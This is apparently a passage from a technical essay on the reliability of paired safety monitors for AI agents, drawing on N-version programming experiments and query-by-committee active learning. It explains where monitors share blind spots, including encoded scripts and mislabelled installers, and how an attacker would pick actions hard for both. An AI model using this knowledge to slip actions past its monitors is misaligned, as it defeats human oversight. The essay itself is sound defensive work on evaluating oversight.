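Each monitor misses 98 risky actions in every row, so testing the monitors separately would not reveal which row applies. Using different methods helps only if different cases are hard for each monitor, which isn't guaranteed. If both monitors receive only the command and the request, `tmp_17` is hard for both, however differently they work.

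A developer also should not expect to reach the top row. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They cite one experiment that found a negative correlation, but call it rather contrived.

Bishop reports strongly negative correlations between some individual faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. In these pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never cause errors on the same input. The equivalent for monitors would be pairing one whose only errors are false alarms with one whose only errors are missed risky actions. This doesn't help when each monitor misses some risky actions.

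A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about the correlation. Because the average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair's expected joint miss rate is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A monitors and a pair of B monitors. But it can be higher than the rate for two monitors built by the better method. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method may be very different from the first and still produce versions too unreliable to be worth adding.

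For example, suppose a developer has a monitor built by method A, which misses 9.8% of risky actions, and can add either a second A monitor or a set of rules whose misses are unrelated to A's hard cases. Two A monitors jointly miss 6.4% of risky actions. If the rules miss 90%, the mixed pair jointly misses 0.9 × 9.8%, or 8.8%, which is worse even though the misses are uncorrelated. The rules are the better choice only if they catch more than about 34% of risky actions.

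### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Nobody knows the difficulty functions for a new system, so these two formulas rarely give a number that a developer can use. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way around this when a complex system, A, is paired with a system, B, that is so simple it might never fail. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is much simpler and does not depend on software.

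Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen case, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one case. The pair fails only if both systems fail, which requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

What remains is the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Perfection is a property of B as a whole, so it does not change from one case to the next. Once pA and pB are known, a failure of A may show that the case is hard, but it doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

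P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The bound has no covariance term, because B's difficulty on individual cases no longer matters. If a learned monitor misses 15% of risky actions and there is a 1% chance that the rules are imperfect, the bound on joint misses is 0.15%. This figure averages over the developer's uncertainty about whether the rules are perfect. Most likely there are no joint misses, but if the rules are imperfect, the rate could be as high as 15%.

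pA and pB are also uncertain, and doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other. For example, if both development teams worked from the same mistaken account of the danger, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes and pessimistically assume that both systems always fail when one is present. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Half of this bound comes from the common causes, so further work on either system alone can reduce it by at most half.

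### Can a rule-based monitor be perfect?

A short set of rules looks like a good candidate for B because anyone can read it and a developer may be able to prove that the code applies every rule exactly as written. However, such a proof shows only that the monitor matches its specification. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by the critical failures the system must prevent, so a rule set that omits a kind of harm is imperfect even if its code has no bugs.

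By this definition, the monitor in the personnel office is imperfect because it clears the export of `staff_copy`. One known miss makes pB equal to 1, so the bound becomes pA, which is no better than using the learned monitor alone. The rules in the earlier example are also imperfect, so the bound there allows all 15 of the learned monitor's misses to be joint misses.

Littlewood and Rushby discuss an airliner incident in which a monitor followed its rule exactly and still did harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor checked for faults in a data connection by looking for implausible readings, including any roll faster than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor registered a connection fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

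The rule was a poor indicator of the fault it was meant to detect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a rule matches the danger better in some cases than in others, so engineers should measure the match "as reliability, not perfection". Difficulty is again a problem, because some dangerous actions will fit the written conditions better than others.

A rule set's performance can depend heavily on its scope. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have stopped in each of two collections, but developers had used one collection to tune the rules and the other to find missing rules. On a third collection, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services and software supply chains, they missed 52.9%.

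The claim that a rule is perfect is more believable when the claim is narrow. A network policy might block every request to pastebin.com, particularly if it checks the requests themselves. A rule that searches commands for the site's name is less likely to catch every request, because a script could assemble the address after it starts running.

Suppose the 60 risky actions that the rules caught in the earlier example were all the risky actions within their scope. Any risky action that both monitors missed must then be one that no rule covers. A developer who is confident in a strong but narrow rule set should therefore test the learned monitor separately on risky actions outside the rules' scope, since an average over all risky actions can hide poor performance on them.

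A monitor with good coverage is also no help if the system ignores its warnings. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit was designed to warn of low fuel, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. An agent system has a similar weakness if a broad permission rule lets actions skip the learned monitor.

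### The difficulty of real agent actions

Developers cannot use any of these models to find out how hard real agent actions are. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for even one input would require running many independently developed programs on it. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is distributed, so they invented the distributions in their examples.

Building many versions of a program is now much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote 48 acceptable versions of a program used in a classic experiment, and that these too failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A developer could train or prompt dozens of monitors and count how many miss each action in a test set. This would estimate θ for that population of monitors, but only on the actions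 in the set. The formulas also require the frequency of each kind of risky action in real use, and the actions that every monitor misses are the least likely to be recorded.

In a study of safeguards against harmful requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the language model gave each kind of harmful answer when no safeguard was present. With one guard model left out, the average φ between pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after they accounted for this measure. Most of the shared failure therefore seems to come from some requests being harder to stop than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. But how readily a model answers a harmful request is a poor guide to how hard it is to recognize a dangerous database export.

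Yang estimated the difficulty of each agent action from how many other monitors erred on it. For pairs of language-model judges, difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the joint misses beyond those expected if the judges erred independently. The share depended on which other monitors Yang used to measure difficulty and on whether referring an action to a person counted as catching it. These estimates vary too much for a developer to predict from them how often a new pair of monitors will miss the same action.

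Averages over ordinary use also stop applying when an attacker chooses the actions. An attacker who knows which actions are hard for the monitors will use those, so the important figure is the highest value of θA × θB among the actions available to them. In the example, this is 64% for two monitors built by the same method, ten times the average joint miss rate. It is only 1.6% for two methods with entirely separate hard cases, but a single kind of action that is hard for both, such as the export of `tmp_17`, would raise it to nearly 100%.

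## Experiments with independently written software

Engineers used disagreement between two programs as a safety signal before anyone had properly measured how often separately written programs fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the wings. The system compared their outputs continuously and disconnected after a set delay if the outputs differed by more than a threshold. The crew could then fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control track switches and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

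Neither system has to identify the faulty program, because each has a safe state to fall back on. Bishop calls this arrangement a fail-safe pair. The equivalent for two monitors is to block every action on which they disagree. A fail-safe pair protects against any fault that affects only one program, but if both programs produce the same wrong output, the error goes undetected and the flaps move or the train proceeds.

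Because working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is expensive, some engineers also proposed running two versions of a program on each input and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments did this and could therefore have missed errors common to both versions. A developer takes the same risk if they label an action harmless whenever two monitors both clear it, and then use those labels to test or train a monitor.

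### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results to make the decision.

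The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 inputs with correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of 200, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million test cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

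Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected under independence. The result was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

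About 80% of individual failures still occurred on inputs where no other program failed, so a comparison with another program chosen at random would have exposed the large majority of failures. But the overlap in failures varied enormously from pair to pair. The table shows five pairs, each with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine. The last column counts inputs on which exactly one of the two programs was right.

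| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures | Only one program failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 613 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 | 1,297 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 | 2,583 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 10,775 |
| 8 and 24 | 323 and 260 | 0.1 | 0 | 583 |

Students at different universities wrote programs 8 and 20, yet program 20 also failed on all 323 inputs where program 8 failed. The two would have looked like a good pair in separate tests, since program 8 was right on 99.97% of inputs and program 20 on 99.91%. Program 20 alone was wrong on another 613 inputs, so someone watching for mismatches would have had some to investigate, but none where program 8 alone was wrong.

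Program 24 would have been a much better partner for program 8, because the two never failed together. Of the 90 pairs across the two universities in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no joint failures. An engineer could not have identified these pairs from the programs' individual failure rates.

### Two wrong outputs can still differ

Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs were different. Each output had 241 values, so one program might get the first condition wrong while another got the ninth wrong. Comparing the full outputs would then show a mismatch, and a fail-safe pair would go to its safe state. A comparison of programs 8 and 20 could therefore have missed at most 323 joint failures, and possibly fewer.

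When the output is only yes or no, as with a launch decision or a monitor's verdict, two wrong outputs always match. A developer can get more information by having each monitor also list, for example, the tables that a command would read. Two monitors that cleared the command for different mistaken reasons might then give different lists. This would also produce more mismatches to look into, many of them about harmless actions.

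### The critics and the reply

The result was unwelcome to supporters of N-version programming, the practice of running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority output. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent the practice, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

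Avizienis and Lyu argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before the acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This may be because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A team that writes both a monitor's rules and its test set could omit the same kind of harm from both.

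Critics also objected that the programmers were students and that the task was small, with a 6-page specification. The UCLA group's later flight-control experiment used a 64-page specification, but its programmers were also students, though paid. Knight and Leveson argue that the extra pages reduced diversity because they specified which algorithms and data structures to use. Knight and Leveson's own experiment gives little reason to expect that professionals would have made fewer errors in common. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience, yet that participant's program had failures that correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student who had none.

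Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system gives a wrong result only when programs make similar errors at the same moment. Knight and Leveson answer that a system that produces no usable output has also failed. Their answer is convincing for a system that must keep operating, such as an aircraft's flight controls, but less so for a fail-safe pair, where two different wrong outputs lead to a red signal rather than a collision.

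Finally, the critics said their own experiment had produced different results, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independent failures. A group led by NASA, which included Kelly, ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

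The critics were right that the development process matters, even if it does not make programs fail independently. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only 4 compared with a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, which had more extensive acceptance tests and closer control over changes to the specification, the average factor was about 13. More of the programs in that experiment had no faults, and fewer faults were shared by several programs.

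The launch task may also exaggerate how often programs fail together. Bishop notes that its specification combines many conditions with "or", which causes the error masking described earlier. Masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence would imply, and Bishop suggests that the task might be close to a worst case. This is a good reason to be careful about applying the result to flight controls, which mostly do arithmetic. It applies less to rule-based monitors, because they often combine their rules with "or" too.

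Redundancy can still help, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have underestimated the resulting failure rate by a factor of about 40.

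### Shared mistakes and shared hard cases

The researchers found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and a preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more programs. In some cases, different programmers made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can treat one point as a corner and measure the angle there. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did.

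However, programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but rounding changes the result when the angles are nearly equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found programs with apparently different logical errors that tended to fail on the same inputs. They conclude that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once, which fits the difficulty models of the previous section. Bishop describes an example from the NASA programs. One module had to detect faulty sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Two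 programs had different faults in this module, but both tended to cause trouble when a sensor's status changed, so the programs failed in the same bursts.

A rule-based monitor and a learned monitor could easily fail in this way. Suppose an agent proposes a script that decodes a long string and runs the result. The rule-based monitor searches for dangerous commands and finds none, because the string is encoded. The learned monitor approves the script because a comment describes it as an installer. The errors are unrelated except that the same action causes both, so a developer who compared the monitors' designs would probably not predict that they would fail together. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such failures.

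### When correct programs disagree

Two programs can also disagree when neither has a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, show that nobody can guarantee that programs will reach the same decision when their decisions depend on comparing numbers of limited precision. In the standard arithmetic of most computers, for example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives a total very slightly above 0.6, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, and then 0.1, gives 0.6. Two programs that add the numbers in these different orders and check whether the total exceeds 0.6 will disagree, although both follow a correct formula.

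How much this matters depends on the system. Bishop explains that a railway signal is either on or off, so rounding is not an issue, while Airbus allows its programs' outputs to differ within set limits. Sometimes several answers are acceptable. If two trains are approaching a junction, a program may stop either one and let the other pass, but it is a problem if two programs choose different trains. Designers can make the programs agree on intermediate results before they continue, though this restricts how differently programmers can write them.

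Monitors can also disagree over borderline cases. A written rule might flag any export of more than 10,000 records, while a learned monitor has only a general idea of what counts as a large export. If an agent exports 10,050 records, the two may well disagree, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from this about whether the export is dangerous. A developer could reduce such disagreements by having one piece of software analyze each command and pass the same summary to both monitors. But an error in that summary would mislead both monitors and remove the disagreement that might have exposed it.

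### Written checks and second opinions

The early experiment closest to pairing rules with a second opinion involved self-checks. A self-check is a condition written into a program to test its results as it runs, such as that a computed distance is never negative. Like a rule-based monitor, it checks for particular signs of trouble without redoing the whole task. In 1990 Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall compared self-checks with voting among launch-interceptor programs. According to Bishop, comparing the programs' outputs revealed 18 of 27 faults, the same number as more labor-intensive methods.

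Both methods found 18 faults, but not necessarily the same 18, and anyone who wants to use both would need to know how many they share. The two sets probably differ somewhat, because a self-check can examine values in the middle of a calculation, which a vote on final results never uses, and a second program can expose an error that nobody thought to write a check for. The same reasoning supports pairing rules with a learned monitor, provided that the developer counts how many risky actions each catches that the other misses.

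How people handle a disagreement also affects how many faults they find. The Project on Diverse Software had teams in England, Norway and Finland write three versions of a program to protect a nuclear reactor. In a repeat of that project, people analyzed all three versions whenever any of them disagreed, and found 31 of 33 faults. In the launch-interceptor study, a fault counted as found only if the majority was right, so two programs with the same error could outvote a correct one. Bishop thinks this may partly explain why the launch-interceptor study found a smaller share of faults. The comparison is imperfect because the programs were different and the reactor team also retested its versions after each repair. It still favors sending disagreements to a person over settling them by majority vote.

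### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

Four decades later, Ron and colleagues repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, with 23 underlying models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. These programs came from different companies' models and were written in different languages, so in principle they were more diverse than the students' programs, which were all in Pascal.

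The AI-written programs were often better than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 failed on none of a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is smaller than in 1986, partly because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

The pairs show a much stronger dependence. Both programs failed at least once in 210 pairs, and in 121 of these they failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1), which no pair of the students' programs did. Using agents from different companies helped a little. Of those pairs, 87 of 158 (55%) had identical failures, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent system. Using different languages helped no more, as 81 of 146 such pairs (55%) had identical failures.

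Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in line, that circle is huge and a much smaller one can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits another condition, whose wording has two readings that give different results in borderline cases. The circle error looks more like the students' mistake with points on a line, where the specification was clear and the programmers left out a case.

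Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain comes from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, because a majority vote is very good at removing the errors of a single unreliable program. The mean for the other 47 programs is about 173.

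Voting was much less effective against the common mistake. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. So in nearly all of the groups that failed, a majority of the programs made almost all of the shared errors. If two of the three programs calculated the wrong circle, the vote rejected the correct answer from the third. Two programs that failed on the same inputs would be even worse as a fail-safe pair, because if their wrong outputs also matched, comparing them would never reveal an error.

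### A test that developers can apply to other pairs

One task can't show how AI-written programs behave in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing whether programs fail independently and applies it to 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers first discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, since a program that does not work at all is little help in studying shared errors.

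The method then compares solutions in pairs. Suppose that one solution fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂. If the failures are unrelated, the second solution's failures should include the same share of the first one's failures as of all tests:

expected joint failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

The score z is the difference between the actual and expected number, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The calculation starts from the number of tests each solution failed, so two poor solutions do not count as related just because both fail often.

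The same calculation works for monitors. With the miss rates used earlier, the rules would miss 80 of 200 risky actions and the learned monitor 30. If the misses are independent, the two monitors should share 80 × 30 / 200 = 12 of them. If they share 26, φ is 0.4 and z is about 5.6, far too high to be chance. In general, z equals φ × √(T − 1), where T is the number of risky actions, so a large test set can give a high z even when the correlation is weak. With about 100 risky actions, a φ of 0.2 gives a z of 2. Developers should therefore use z to decide whether the misses are correlated and φ to judge how strongly.

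On ordinary tests, Nogueira and colleagues found that 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 71.8%. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of this correlation arises because some tests are harder than others, and separating the edge cases removes only part of that effect. The source of the correlation matters more to a developer deciding whether a differently built monitor would help than to one who wants to know how many risky actions two monitors both miss, for whom it makes no difference.

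Nogueira and colleagues also found that 88% of solutions were reliable, meaning they passed every test for a problem. Voting among five solutions raised this to 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Combining languages helped less than combining models, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Running a learned monitor with two differently worded prompts is therefore unlikely to produce two independent results.

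The most reliable pair of models reached 97% in groups of three, which did not beat the best single model, a member of that pair that reached 98% alone. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the twelve models did not include the largest available ones and contest problems are small and precisely specified. Even so, a second monitor must be compared with using the better monitor alone. Review on disagreement has an advantage over voting, since a weaker second monitor cannot overrule the first but can still flag an action for a person to review.

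Programs that often disagreed could still share a weakness. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same cause. The problem depends on how values are arranged on a grid, and the solutions used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Similarly, two monitors could disagree on many exports while both ignoring where the data came from.

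### One specification or two

Monitors that miss many risky actions cannot produce ratios as large as those in these experiments. Programs 8 and 20 could fail together about a thousand times as often as independence would imply only because each failed rarely. For the two monitors in the earlier 100,000-action example, the ratio is at most 15 to 6, or 2.5. Joint misses are a bigger problem for such monitors than for the students' programs, but less of the problem comes from correlation and more from the monitors' individual weaknesses.

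A more important difference is that all the programs in each launch experiment had the same specification and the same task, which made some errors very hard to remove. In a German experiment with reactor-shutdown software, described by Bishop, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of those 12 survived acceptance testing, compared with 8 of the programmers' own 92. Two monitors built from the same list of dangers would probably have the same problem, since a test set based on that list would not cover any danger left off it.

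Monitors can have different specifications. Bishop argues that protective systems with different functions may make more sense than several versions of one function, because they also give some protection when the requirements are wrong. The Canadian CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can stop the reactor on its own. A rule-based monitor that limits where data can go and a learned monitor that judges what the user authorized could provide similar protection.

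Separate specifications also change what a disagreement means. When two launch programs disagreed, at least one had a fault, except in borderline cases. In the earlier example of the requested `employees` backup, each monitor applies its own specification correctly, although one verdict is still wrong about whether the action is risky. Repairing either monitor would not prevent the next such disagreement. The developer would have to decide whether a user's request is enough to permit the export of a sensitive table.

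## Committee disagreement as a way to choose what people label

A person who settles a disagreement between two monitors also produces a labeled example, which the developer can use to improve either monitor. Active learning is the study of how a program should choose the examples that people label, and researchers in the field have used disagreement to make that choice since the early 1990s. They have proved that a few well-chosen labels can sometimes replace hundreds of random ones, but the proofs rely on assumptions that a pair of safety monitors does not meet. Researchers have also since explained how labeling only the disagreements can leave shared mistakes uncorrected.

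### Query by committee

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed a method that starts with a set of hypotheses, which are candidate rules for classifying a case. The hypotheses that fit every label so far form the version space. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Draw an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space to serve as the committee.
2. Go through unlabeled cases until one splits the committee in half.
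3. Ask a person for the correct label of that case.
4. Discard every hypothesis that contradicts the label, and draw a new committee from the rest.

The best case to have a person label is one that splits the committee evenly, because either answer should eliminate about half of the remaining hypotheses. If 90% of them would flag a case, the person will probably flag it too, and the label will eliminate only the other 10%.

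Seung and colleagues illustrate the method with the game of high-low, in which one player guesses a number and the other answers "higher" or "lower". For a similar example with monitors, suppose exports are risky above some unknown number of rows. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and all export sizes in that range are equally common. A person has labeled a 200-row export harmless and a 600-row export risky, so the threshold must lie between 200 and 600.

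Two committee members drawn from that range might have thresholds of 310 and 480 rows. Both clear an export of 150 rows and flag one of 800, as the earlier labels already imply. They disagree about an export of 400 rows, so the person labels it. If the label is "harmless", the range shrinks to between 400 and 600, and the next two members are drawn from there.

If a share F of the remaining thresholds would flag an export, two random committee members disagree about it with probability 2F(1 − F). Before the new label, that probability was 50% for an export of 400 rows and 18% for one of 240 rows, which a tenth of the thresholds would flag. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives the same formula for two separately built monitors, but here each new label changes F.

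With a committee of two and no initial labels, each new label narrows the range of possible thresholds to 60% of its previous width on average. After 10 labels, about 0.6% of the original range remains, and a threshold drawn from it misclassifies about 0.2% of exports. Labeling 10 random exports instead would leave an average error of 5.6%, and reaching 0.2% would take about 330 random labels.

The method reduces labeling but not computing time. Seung and colleagues point out that disagreements become harder to find as the members improve. In this example, an error of 0.2% means the members disagree on only one export in 500. That rarity matters little for an agent system that produces thousands of unlabeled actions a day.

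### When error falls exponentially

*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) extended the result beyond simple games. Its algorithm draws two new hypotheses for each case, requests a label only if the two disagree, and stops after a long enough run of agreements.

Their theorem has two main conditions. First, the hypotheses must have a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of cases they can label in every possible combination. For thresholds, d is 1 because no threshold can flag the smaller of two exports and clear the larger. Second, every requested label must yield, on average, more than a fixed number of bits of information, g. An answer that halves the version space yields one bit.

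If both conditions hold, then with probability greater than 1 − δ the final error is below ε and the number of labels is less than

10(d + 1)/g × ln(4m/δ)

Here m is the maximum number of unlabeled cases the program examines. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and error falls exponentially as labels accumulate. For the threshold example, g is about 0.84 bits. With δ at 5%, the formula gives about 490 labels for an error of 1% and about 550 for an error of 0.1%. Both figures are far more than the method needs, but by this formula, cutting the error tenfold takes only about 12% more labels. With random labeling, it would take about ten times as many.

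A program could gain plenty of information from its questions and still miss some kinds of cases entirely. Suppose one threshold applies to the number of rows in an export and another to the number of recipients of an email. A program that always made up the most informative question about exports would gain a full bit each time but learn nothing about emails. Query by committee avoids this because it takes its questions from the real stream of cases, where the members keep disagreeing about emails.

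The proof assumes that the correct rule is one of the hypotheses and is no less likely than the others that fit the labels. A random committee member is then as likely to disagree with the correct rule as with another random member, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. A long run of agreements is therefore good evidence that few errors remain.

### Why two fixed monitors are different

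Now suppose that two finished monitors have thresholds of 310 and 480, and that the true threshold is 220. Both will wrongly clear every export of 250 rows. Under query by committee, one in eight of the thresholds between 200 and 600 would flag such an export, so two new members would have about a 22% chance of disagreeing about it, and a person would probably label one before long. The shared error disappears because the committee's members keep changing.

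Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a related algorithm that requests a label whenever any two of the hypotheses remaining in the version space disagree. If they all agree, the program can fill in the label itself, because the correct hypothesis is among them. Agreement between two monitors does not give this guarantee, because thousands of other reasonable monitors might have flagged the action.

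For some agent actions, such as the export of `tmp_17`, the command and the request do not reveal the danger, so no correct hypothesis is available. Dasgupta shows that if the best hypothesis in such a case has an error rate of ν, then for some kinds of data, any active learner needs a number of labels proportional to at least ν²/ε² to get within ε of that rate. With ν at 5%, getting within 0.1 percentage points takes about 100 times as many labels as getting within 1. Choosing what to label can still be worthwhile, since random labeling may need around 20 times as many labels, but the savings are no longer exponential.

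The proofs also require correct labels. If a reviewer calls the 400-row export harmless when the true threshold is 350, the method discards the correct threshold, and every later committee agrees that 370 rows are safe. Freund and colleagues left the case of noisy labels open. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) warns that methods that seek out uncertain cases may fit such mistakes.

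### Informative cases and dangerous ones

A committee with more than two members can also rank disagreements. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, studied how to select the most informative examples this way. One common measure, according to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), is vote entropy. If V(y) of C members vote for label y, then

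vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) × log₂(V(y)/C)

where the sum runs over the labels that receive votes. For ten monitors that can flag or clear an action, it takes these values:

| Monitors that flag the action | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 |

Committee members need not be trained models. *DALL* (2026), a tool for labeling data, uses labeling functions as the committee and selects examples on which they conflict. With only two members, vote entropy is 1 bit for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, so it cannot rank disagreements for human review.

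The table also shows that the actions most useful to label are not always the most dangerous. An action that nine monitors flag gets the same score as one that a single monitor flags, although the first is probably much more likely to be risky. An action that all ten flag scores zero because the developer expects to learn nothing from labeling it, but the system needs to stop that action most. Likewise, once a model has learned that a full export of the `employees` table is risky, labeling another such export adds little, but the system must still stop every unauthorized export.

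An export just above a size limit may do little harm whether it is allowed or blocked, but reviewing it may still help a developer decide where to set the limit. A team that reviews disagreements to stop harm should therefore start with the actions most likely to be harmful, while a team collecting training data should prefer the cases where its model's predictions are least certain. If one queue serves both purposes, time spent reviewing instructive borderline cases leaves less for probable data leaks.

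### Retraining on disagreements alone

Using the current model to choose which cases people label can leave the same mistake in place forever. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example that fits exports well. Cases lie along a line in four groups, and the program must choose one threshold. Suppose the line runs from small exports to large ones. The first group, with 45% of the cases, is harmless. The second, with 5%, is risky (short lists of salaries, say). The third, also with 5%, is harmless in its lower half and risky in its upper half. The fourth, with the remaining 45%, is risky.

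A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the first threshold falls near the middle, in the third group. If the program then always requests a label for the export nearest its current threshold, it requests labels only from the third group and never for the salary lists, which it confidently clears. Even with unlimited labels, its error stays at 5%, while a threshold below the second group would have an error of 2.5%. Dasgupta notes that keeping the whole version space avoids this problem, because thresholds on both sides of the second group remain possible until someone labels a case from it.

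Two monitors retrained only on their reviewed disagreements can have the same problem. In the earlier example with φ = 0.4, each 100,000 actions include 29 risky ones on which the monitors disagree and 13 that both miss. After ten such batches, reviewers have labeled 290 risky actions, but none of the 130 that both monitors missed. If the training data also included every action that both monitors cleared, labeled "harmless", the problem would get worse because 130 of those labels would be wrong.

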